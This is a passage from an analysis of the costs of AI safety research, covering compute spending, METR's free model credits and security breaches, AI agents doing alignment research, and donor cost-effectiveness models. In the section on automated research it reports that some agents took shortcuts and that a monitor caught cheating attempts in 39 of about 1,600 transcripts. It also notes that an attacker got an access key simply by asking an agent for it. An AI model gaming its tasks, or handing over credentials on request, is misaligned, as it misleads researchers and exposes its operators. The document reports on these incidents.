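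### Buying computing or getting it as a grant

Many groups rent GPUs from cloud companies. At an assumed $3 an hour per GPU, an eight-GPU machine that runs all year costs about $210,000, more than the highest salary in FAR.AI's most recent advertisement for a research scientist. Renting by the hour avoids paying for idle machines.

Researchers who study a company's closed model usually pay per use and need no hardware of their own, but they can't examine the model's internal workings. Those who want to do so often use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

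Some companies give away credits for their own services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later training and filtering dangerous information out of training data. The maximum award would cover about four fifths of what FAR.AI spent on technology per employee, but only if Tinker suited the work. A group can't use credits to pay a researcher, but a cash grant such as Coefficient Giving's to Resolution can cover both hiring and computing.

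Safety teams inside frontier labs compete for their employer's computing with paying customers and with colleagues who make models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to alignment over four years. Gan also models a scenario that assumes safety research gets 5% of a lab's computing.

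### Free access and independence

METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. METR takes no money from AI companies and has said that it does not accept payment for evaluating their models.

METR has not published what this free use is worth, but a theft allows a rough estimate. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use so many credits. If its normal use were on the same scale, it would be worth about $10 million a year, more than the $8.2 million METR spent in total in 2024. The true amount could be much lower, since METR also blamed gaps in its monitoring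 for the delay.

Free credits make METR look cheaper than a group that does the same work and pays for its models. Donors do save money as long as the companies providing the credits continue to do so. If the companies stopped, METR would need more money or would have to run fewer tests.

The arrangement could also compromise an evaluator's independence, because a company could cut off one whose reports it disliked. The Indian Express described the credits as something METR gets in exchange for helping to test models. METR says that donations from elsewhere let it choose its own research and help keep that research accurate. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts and uses its reports on companies to disclose any that remain.

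Donors could replace METR's credits for public models, but they can't buy access to unreleased ones, so METR would still depend on the AI companies' cooperation.

Access can also come with limits on what METR may publish. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. To its credit, METR disclosed the cuts and acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than it would like, but outsiders still can't check the conclusions.

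### The cost of security

An evaluator that holds keys to unreleased models is an attractive target for hackers. In May 2026 METR learned that hackers were targeting it. They were apparently after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent fake messages to staff.

Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query unpublished evaluation data through a public website. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive data. An outside security researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, and its staff temporarily lost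 access to sensitive data.

Before the theft in March, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server through a web application that AI had largely written. A bug silently switched off the login page, and the attacker got an agent's access key by asking the agent for it. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key gave access only to public ones. Free credits made the theft harder to spot, because METR had no bill to check and couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

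METR had extensive protections before these incidents. As METR (2026) explained in February, only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff get individual training in which someone asks them awkward questions about confidential matters. METR restricts which programs can run on its computers and commissions security tests and audits at least once a year. These measures take up researchers' time and limit what they can say. For example, staff should avoid sweeping comparisons between AI companies except in official statements.

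After the incidents, METR hired a head of security, planned to hire a full-time security engineer and bought more help from Calif, its security consultancy. It has not published the total cost. The cyber investigator it advertised for in 2026 would earn about $490,000 at the middle of the salary range, equal to 6% of METR's spending in 2024. That salary adds nearly $20,000 per person when spread over 25 technical staff, and would add $98,000 per person in a team of five. A small group may therefore do better to work only with public models, unless its research requires unreleased ones.

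### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, which moves spending from salaries to computing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

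The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At the $400 an hour estimated earlier for a METR researcher, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $44,800. This comparison favours the agents because the $18,000 excludes the time people spent designing the problem and choosing a different starting direction for each agent. The researchers were also adapting older methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

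The agents' results also needed checking. Some agents found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, it produced no measurable improvement.

A later Anthropic project had more success with larger models. Agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, agents closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

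The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, though it released the software so that others can repeat the work.

Even cheap agents can run up a large computing bill because one person can direct many of them. Nine agents running day and night for a year at $22 an hour would cost about $1.7 million, more than two researchers would cost on METR's terms. A group that works this way may need fewer junior staff, but it needs a much larger computing budget and someone to choose the problems and check the answers.

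Commentators disagree about how this bill will change. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, and argues that this share hasn't grown as models have improved. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that the cost of running agents could rise faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make them less competitive with people over time.

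Redwood's estimate may leave out failed attempts, but doubling it to allow for them still gives only 6%. However, the estimate covers the cost of running the model and not the cost of experiments, which can be far higher in machine learning research.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to include the cost of experiments when comparing AI agents with people. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person make the same improvement. The agent does better than the person on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

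METR estimated the labour cost of making training faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The two contributors it interviewed had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the estimates because those for the six records had been too low. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

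If A(x) is the percentage speed-up an agent achieves with x dollars, the horizon is the budget x at which:

A(x) = x / 2,500

METR then ran six AI models, giving each up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. People would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

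The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target. At METR's rate, the useful part of Opus 4.8's work would have cost about $2,250 in human labour.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and probably used them wastefully, but METR doubted that a more efficient set-up would increase the maximum speed-up or change the horizon dramatically. The human contributors were much more frugal. At 24 hours per record, their 25 records took about 600 hours, worth $90,000. They spent less than a tenth of that on computing, so METR left it out of the human cost.

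The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's $150 an hour is based on a junior researcher's salary of $300,000. At the full cost of $400 an hour, 16 hours of work would cost $6,400, which falls between the last two rows. An employer with METR's costs should therefore be willing to spend more on agents than the main estimate suggests.

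### Results with newer models

The models in METR's study are already out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study omitted Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in a related contest, in which agents try to improve the training algorithm. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, Opus 5 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5.

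These results don't give a horizon in dollars, and the models ran for different lengths of time. Fable 5 took 8.7 days to reach its best result, and Opus 4.8 took three days. GPT-5.5 also did far worse relative to Opus 4.8 than in METR's study, so the ranking depends on the task and set-up. Still, Fable 5's lead is large enough to suggest that its horizon would be well above $3,300. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires.

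The horizon study did not measure people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. At $400 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $1,440, so an employer could pay up to that much more to use the newer model on such a task without losing money.

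## Calculating the cost of a unit of research

The simplest way to measure the cost of research is to divide a group's yearly spending by its number of researchers. Anyone can calculate this from public accounts, but it treats all researchers as equally useful. A donor comparing two groups also needs to know how able the researchers are, how much their topics matter, what would have happened without them and what additional funding would buy, although adjusting for each of these makes the estimate less certain.

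### Spending per researcher

Suppose group A spends $3 million a year on 10 researchers and group B spends $9 million on 15. A year of one researcher's work costs $300,000 at A and $600,000 at B. B may cost more because it pays more or runs expensive experiments, not because it is wasteful. But it is the better buy only if its average researcher produces more than twice as much value as A's.

The cost per person can differ widely between organisations. Forethought budgeted about $317,000 per staff member for 2026, while a technical employee on METR's terms costs roughly $789,000.

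Sempere (2021) pointed out in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that many groups list affiliates who work part time or are studying for a doctorate elsewhere. That makes it hard to tell how many full-time people a budget supports.

Sempere found clear figures for only a few groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, expected to spend $1.83 million on 13.7 full-time-equivalent staff in 2021, or about $134,000 each. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had a budget of about $3 million for 19 staff in 2020, or about $158,000 each. Both figures are too old to show what a researcher costs now.

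### Ability, relevance and the counterfactual

A donor can turn researchers into a rough measure of research value by multiplying their number by three weights:

value per $1 million = (N × a × r × c) / budget in millions of dollars

Here N is the number of researchers, a is their average ability compared with a standard researcher, and r is the relevance of their work compared with a standard topic. The last weight, c, is the share of the value that would not have existed without the group.

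Suppose B's researchers are 50% more able than A's and work on topics that matter twice as much. They are also in greater demand, so they would have produced 30% of the value of their work at other organisations anyway, compared with 10% for A's researchers.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per $1 million | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| After ability (A 1.0, B 1.5) | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| After relevance (A 1.0, B 2.0) | 3.33 | 5.00 |
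| After the counterfactual (A 0.9, B 0.7) | 3.00 | 3.50 |

B's score starts at half of A's and ends 17% higher. But if B's topics were only 1.7 times as relevant as A's, A would score slightly higher, and nobody can measure relevance that precisely.

The ranking can also change for the next $1 million. Suppose A already has good candidates and can hire three more researchers at $300,000 each, while B has to raise everyone's pay by $25,000 to attract one more. B's new researcher costs $625,000 and the raises for the other 15 cost $375,000, for a total of $1 million. With the same weights as before, A adds 2.7 units of value and B adds 2.1, so A now ranks higher.

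That conclusion assumes that A's new people are as productive as its current ones. If the new people achieve only two thirds as much because A's senior staff have no time to supervise them, A adds 1.8 units and B is ahead again. The comparison also assumes that no other donor would have paid for A's hires.

### Larks's yearly reviews

A donor who writes as Larks compared AI safety groups each year from 2016 to 2021 without weights like these. Larks read much of what each group had published that year, judged its quality and compared that with the group's spending, which gave an impression of average cost-effectiveness. Larks also estimated each group's runway, counting pledged grants as well as cash, to see how urgently it needed money.

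The 2021 review covered MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), among others.

| | CHAI | MIRI | GCRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2021 | $1.25 million | about $7.5 million | $415,000 |
| Planned spending in 2022 | $1.75 million | about $6 million | $350,000 |
| Cash and pledges | $11 million | $30 million | $600,000 |
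| Runway in years | about 6 | about 5 | 1.7 |

MIRI spent six times as much as CHAI and kept most of its research private, while CHAI published so much that Larks could discuss only a sample. CHAI therefore published far more papers per dollar. But some of CHAI's work had little to do with catastrophic risks from AI, and Larks thought MIRI's mathematical research was especially unlikely to happen anywhere else. So MIRI may have scored higher on the formula's relevance and counterfactual terms.

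Larks doubted that a charity needed reserves to cover much more than 18 months of spending, and both CHAI and MIRI had enough for several years. Two years earlier, CHAI's reserves had covered about 2.2 years and MIRI's about 1.4, so a donor who relied on an old review could have badly misjudged who needed money.

Larks wrote the final decision in a simple cipher so that readers could form their own view first. Larks explained that many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others disclosed too little to evaluate. Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individual researchers, even though its public reporting had been weak that year. Larks therefore used output per dollar to help judge the groups, but did not choose where to give on that basis alone.

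Larks acknowledged that judging groups by past output favours established ones over new ones. Larks focused on papers partly because outreach is hard to measure, said the proofs were generally unchecked, and called the reserve figures "suggestive only". By 2021 Larks also had many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, and told readers to assume that a conflict could affect any verdict.

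Secret research was another problem. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, Larks noted that a group might withhold results because they were dangerous or because it had none worth publishing, and gave MIRI little credit for the secret work. Larks's caution looks justified, since MIRI announced in December 2020 that the research programmes it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down.

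The reviews ended after 2021. Larks, in the discussion of *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023), described them as a huge amount of somewhat painful work that helped an unknown number of people. Some donors had said that the reviews influenced them, but they generally did not say by how much, and sometimes they mentioned it only years later.

### Sempere's attempt to add numbers

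In 2021, Sempere tested whether numbers could improve on this kind of judgement by evaluating a dozen organisations concerned with the long-term future, most of which Larks had not reviewed in detail. Sempere listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate each group's impact, then tried to answer some of them. The project did not produce a ranking, because too many answers were uncertain and the groups' work had no common unit.

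A group's cost per researcher depends heavily on which researchers are counted. Sempere skimmed the past work of researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and judged that about five shared Sempere's priorities, four were unclear and 14 were either working on other things or unproductive. Larks recorded that the centre spent $1.3 million in 2021. That comes to about $57,000 for each of the 23 researchers, $144,000 if the 14 are excluded, and $260,000 if only the five are counted. The first figure is so low that many of the 23 probably worked part time or had other funding.

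Commenters called this assessment "almost unfairly subjective", and the centre also works on risks other than AI. But ignoring relevance would be a judgement too, because it would treat all 23 researchers as equally valuable to the donor.

Sempere measured the output of the forum LessWrong by readers' votes. If posts that receive 100 votes in total are worth two weeks of a researcher's time, the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 represent about 17 years of research, from a site with only about six staff. This makes LessWrong look very productive, but Sempere considered whether people would have written many of the same posts elsewhere to be one of the key open questions.

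Changing a model's inputs can also change its conclusion. A model from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as nuclear war, gave a 95% chance that the next dollar would do more good at the Alliance than in AI safety. With Sempere's own inputs, the chance fell to about 50%.

Looking back at individual grants was a little easier. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants made at least two years earlier.

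| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Sempere found the result intuitively disappointing but thought it could be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

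The grants with little information received more than a third of the money, so the true rate could be quite different. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private because a negative public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one would be worse. Sempere later counted two significant mistakes in the review.

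### The QARY model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, published models that used the common unit Sempere had lacked, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works in the present, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

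CAIS wanted to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety, so it added up the research each participant might do over the next 60 years. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the formula is:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

| Term | Meaning | Values CAIS used |
|---|---|---|
| s | Value of the person's role compared with a research scientist | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
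| a | Research ability compared with the machine learning average | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| h(t) | Share of a 2,000-hour working year spent on research | 1 for full-time research |
| r(t) | Relevance compared with adversarial robustness | 0 for work of limited relevance to safety, 10 for trojans |
| p(t) | Productivity compared with the person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a doctorate |
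| d(t) | Discount for research done later | Value falls by 20% a year |
| q(t) | Probability that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calculated a programme's benefit as the difference between participants' quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with and without the programme. It then divided that difference by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

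In a simplified example without discounts, a $200,000 programme trains 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. They graduate in two years and work until year 60. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

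CAIS compared the programmes with two ways of funding research directly. Paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year produces 84 QARYs. The scientist has 10 times the average ability and the topic has 10 times the standard relevance, which gives 100 QARYs before adjustments for time and productivity. Paying a doctoral student $250,000 over five years produces only 8.7 QARYs, mainly because CAIS valued a student's work at a tenth of a scientist's.

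| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Doctoral student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
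| Trojan detection contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The scientist would produce fewer QARYs per dollar at today's prices. At METR's estimated cost of $789,000 a year, the same 84 QARYs would come to about 106 per $1 million.

### Why the results differ by a factor of 6,000

CAIS built its estimates in stages, so readers can see why those for the Atlas Fellowship and the conference social differ.

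| Adjustments included so far | Atlas, QARYs per $1 million | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 34,000 | about 2,300 |
| Chance of a research career and type of role | 39 | 77,000 | about 2,000 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 394,000 | about 1,200 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the time discount | 4.7 | 29,000 | about 6,200 |

Most of the gap between the social and Atlas comes from the cost per person. This was about $15 for the social and roughly $80,000 for Atlas, judging by the number of Atlas participants that the first stage implies. Atlas did better than the social on the next two adjustments, but the final one cut its result about 70-fold, compared with about 14-fold for the social, because Atlas's teenagers would not start research for years.

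The time discount is open to dispute. CAIS argued that early researchers shape a new field, so the value of a year of research falls by 20% for each year it is delayed, and it thought even 30% was plausible. At 20%, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once better models exist could reasonably discount much less, or even prefer later work. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

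Relevance affects the result even more. CAIS acknowledged that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result a thousandfold. It also described its inputs as first guesses, many second-hand and made with little thought. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the fellowship's main organisers, who were too busy, and it ignored any benefits of Atlas outside technical safety research.

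The social's result also depends on a surprisingly large effect per attendee. A reader who examined the code calculated that each attendee added about half a QARY, although CAIS had counted anyone who stayed more than about five minutes. If the true effect were a hundredth as large, the social would still score 290 QARYs per $1 million, more than the scientist, but it would add only 1.5 QARYs in total. Nobody can spend $1 million on such events at the same rate of return, so the figure of 29,000 is little help in deciding where to put a large grant.

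### Objections to the ability and role weights

CAIS gave Atlas participants an ability weight of about 1.1, summer course participants 0.9 and doctoral students in the student group 1.5. Readers questioned where these weights came from, and one asked which of the model's inputs were based on evidence and which on CAIS's own opinions.

Another reader was puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years of research. Someone replied, explaining the factors of 10 for ability and relevance. But a different reader could not find the ability factor in the published parameter files, where every ability setting was 1.

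The case for direct funding depends on that factor. If the scientist had average ability, a year's work would produce 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million, slightly less than the summer course. If the other assumptions hold, direct funding is the better choice for a donor who can reliably pick people 10 times better than average, and several of the programmes would be a better use of other donors' money.

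The role weights affect the result just as much. A professor counts for as much as 100 engineers, and a scientist for as much as 10. A defender of the weights pointed out that the average scientist probably has more than 10 times as many citations as the average doctoral student. But citations are weak evidence for the weights, because an engineer who builds the software for everyone's experiments may get few of them.

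### The price of a new researcher

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) used a simpler unit, the cost of bringing one more researcher into the field. AI Safety Camp forms teams that work on a research project for a few weeks under a mentor. The camp's organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for the assessment. Arb's two directors had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

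Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants from three online camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and had at least one publication afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or related fields left eight people (7.9% of participants) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If it had changed nobody else's career, the rate would be 1.6% of all 249 participants. They settled on a rate of 5% to 10%, and assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The last column below adds the 1.6% rate.

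| Yearly budget | 10% become researchers | 5% | 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each | $37,500 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each | $187,500 each |

The assessment's full range is $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, but its summary gives only $12,000 to $30,000, and the organisers repeated that narrower range in their funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The estimate could also be too low, because people who apply to a safety camp are already interested in the field and some of the eight might have entered it without the camp.

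In a comment on the assessment, Holton converted the $30,000 figure into QARYs by assuming that each new researcher does 10 years of quality-adjusted work:

10 QARYs / $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

The closest match to this among CAIS's results is the undergraduate stipends, at 340. Holton thought it was similar to the result for CAIS's undergraduate summer course, but the course scored only 19.

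The 333 was also too high. Joel Becker, another commenter, noted that CAIS counted engineers as a tenth of a scientist, and that with a 20% discount, even an endless career adds up to only five years of present-day research. Holton then reduced the 10 years to 4.5 and assumed that half the new researchers became scientists, ignoring the engineers. This gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the researchers started work would halve that, and the camp would then score about the same as funding a doctoral student.

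Even this corrected figure leaves out most of the cost of the research. Holton and Yagudin estimated that funding an existing researcher costs $80,000 a year, so 10 years of work would cost $800,000, compared with $30,000 for the camp. If safety donors paid all of it, the camp's 75 QARYs per $1 million would drop to about 3. The donors would get the later research for free if universities or companies paid for it. CAIS's training programmes and events have the same advantage over its scientist, because the scientist's cost includes the salary for doing the research.

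Ryan Kidd of MATS raised a related objection to Holton and Yagudin's comparison of $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work with about $40,000 to create a new researcher. He called this a false equivalence because the field can't have good researchers without first training them. He also thought that mentors were scarcer than money, and noted that some people attend both the camp and MATS. If both programmes count such a person in full, their combined results count that person twice.

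### Could AI safety have its own GiveWell?

GiveWell estimates how much good charities do per dollar, mostly in global health, and publishes its reasoning so that ordinary donors can use it. Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025) whether anyone did the same for AI safety. Trazzi wanted estimates, even very rough ones, of things like how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would reduce the risk of human extinction by 2035.

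Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models on commission, answered that no such evaluator existed and that nobody could make these estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Anyone who tried would have to invent important inputs, and different inputs would give radically different answers. CAIS's thousandfold range for relevance supports this. Dickens still thought that people undervalued such estimates and should produce more of them.

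Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at what is now Coefficient Giving and previously at GiveWell, thought estimates would also go out of date too quickly. GiveWell can rely on studies that take many years, because a malaria net does much the same job when the study ends as when it began. In AI safety, a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party.

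Zabel also doubted that there were enough small and medium-sized donors to make the work worthwhile. That may change once more Anthropic employees can donate their shares.

Publishing cost-effectiveness estimates also has drawbacks. Austin Chen of Manifund observed that people in AI safety mostly know one another, so criticising a group in public is socially difficult. Few people can do the analysis well, and large funders have little reason to publish theirs because they will get money either way. A Longview adviser confirmed in the same thread that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year.

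Longview's practice weakens the argument that the numbers are too uncertain to use. Funders have to choose between groups anyway, and publishing an estimate at least lets others see and challenge its assumptions. In the 2023 discussion that Eevee began, Ozzie Gooen argued that the field lacked candid evaluation because so many of its members were friendly with each other. One donor cited the lack of an evaluator as one of several reasons for not donating to such causes.

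Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave two quick examples of how to use rough numbers. In one, Larsen gave a proposed law on training advanced AI a 4% chance of passing and guessed that, if passed, it would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 in a million.

Larsen also estimated the value of a year of research by an average MATS participant. He assumed that about 3,000 years of work so far had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed to avoid catastrophe. The year's value is then 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or less than two in a million. By these estimates, the attempt to pass the law is worth more than 200 times as much as the year of research.

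Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought 10 hours' work on each could narrow the uncertainty a lot. But Larsen admitted that a badly designed law could make things worse, with an effect of minus five percentage points instead of plus one. More work can't easily settle which effect a law would have before it passes. Another commenter, CEvans, worried that a single figure this uncertain would mislead donors who didn't know the field well.

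Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by measuring earlier steps. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, pointed out that evaluators can check whether a detection method finds known viruses without waiting for a catastrophe. An AI safety evaluator could similarly check whether a monitoring method catches a model that misbehaves in tests. CEvans replied that such results don't show how much the overall risk falls, so they are most useful for comparing projects with the same aim.

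In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) compared video channels by minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. They chose videos partly because technical safety research is harder to assess, so their method doesn't transfer to most groups that employ researchers. In April 2026, co-author Austin Chen said that Manifund had no further evaluations of this kind planned.

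Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, thought a general ranking was bound to fail because people disagree too deeply about how AI will develop. Nanda suggested estimating what an extra $1 million would achieve under each of several sets of assumptions. A donor who expects very capable AI within a few years could then use different estimates from a donor who expects it in 20 years.

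## How funders compare research groups in practice

The largest funders of AI safety research rarely publish numerical estimates, such as QARYs, for the groups they support. At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and argues for it to senior colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks part-time evaluators how much good more money would do at each group, then uses software to calculate grants from their answers. Both funders consider costs, but neither simply ranks groups by cost per researcher.

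### An application to Coefficient Giving

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reads a proposal, investigates it and, if it seems worth funding, writes a recommendation for senior staff. Julian Hazell described the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), after two and a half years on the AI governance team. Grantmakers need a view on which dangers matter most, which parts of the problem deserve priority, who already works on them and what is holding the best groups back. They also have to judge whether a team can carry out its plan, which they can't tell from the plan alone.

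A grantmaker can reshape a proposal instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Hazell mentioned asking for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, changing the length of the grant, suggesting an extra hire, and making the second half of the money depend on milestones. The budget in an application is therefore negotiable, and a group can receive more than it asked for.

A grant also has to do more good than other uses of the same money. According to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, the organisation tries to make the last dollar it spends in each area do the same amount of good, and it often makes rough calculations of a grant's expected impact. It sets its threshold as a multiple of a benchmark, and in 2026 it lowered that multiple from 2,000 to 1,000, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post about its global health giving. With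 the threshold halved, a project can cost twice as much for the same benefits and still qualify. In AI safety, plausible inputs can change an estimate a thousandfold, so applying a threshold like this requires much more judgement.

A good group may not get all the money it could use. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) gave four possible reasons in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The group may want money from other funders, or its extra spending may do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's threshold. It may also have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to have time to investigate. Only the threshold reason involves a judgment about cost-effectiveness, so other donors can't infer from a lack of funding that Coefficient Giving judged a plan too expensive.

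Published grant pages give funders little help in comparing research groups. In 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $10.7 million to Redwood over 18 months. Its stated reasons were that the grant followed earlier support and fell within its focus on risks from advanced AI. These reasons don't show how many researchers the money would pay for or which other groups were competing for it.

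Coefficient Giving increasingly helps start the organisations it funds. It picks a gap in the field and looks for a founder to fill it, as with *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders. Muehlhauser said this takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications or renewing grants, but that many important gaps had attracted no good applications. The AI governance team closed a public call for proposals to make time for this work. An organisation that doesn't exist yet has no record of spending or research to compare, so the choice depends even more on the founder.

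### How the S-process works

An application to SFF first goes to "speculators", people chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser, who can approve an early payment called a speculation grant. An applicant without one isn't guaranteed a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.

The remaining applications go to a panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. For 2026 it planned six for its main track and three each for its freedom and fairness tracks. They use the S-process, short for "simulation process", in which each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021 recommenders defined each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

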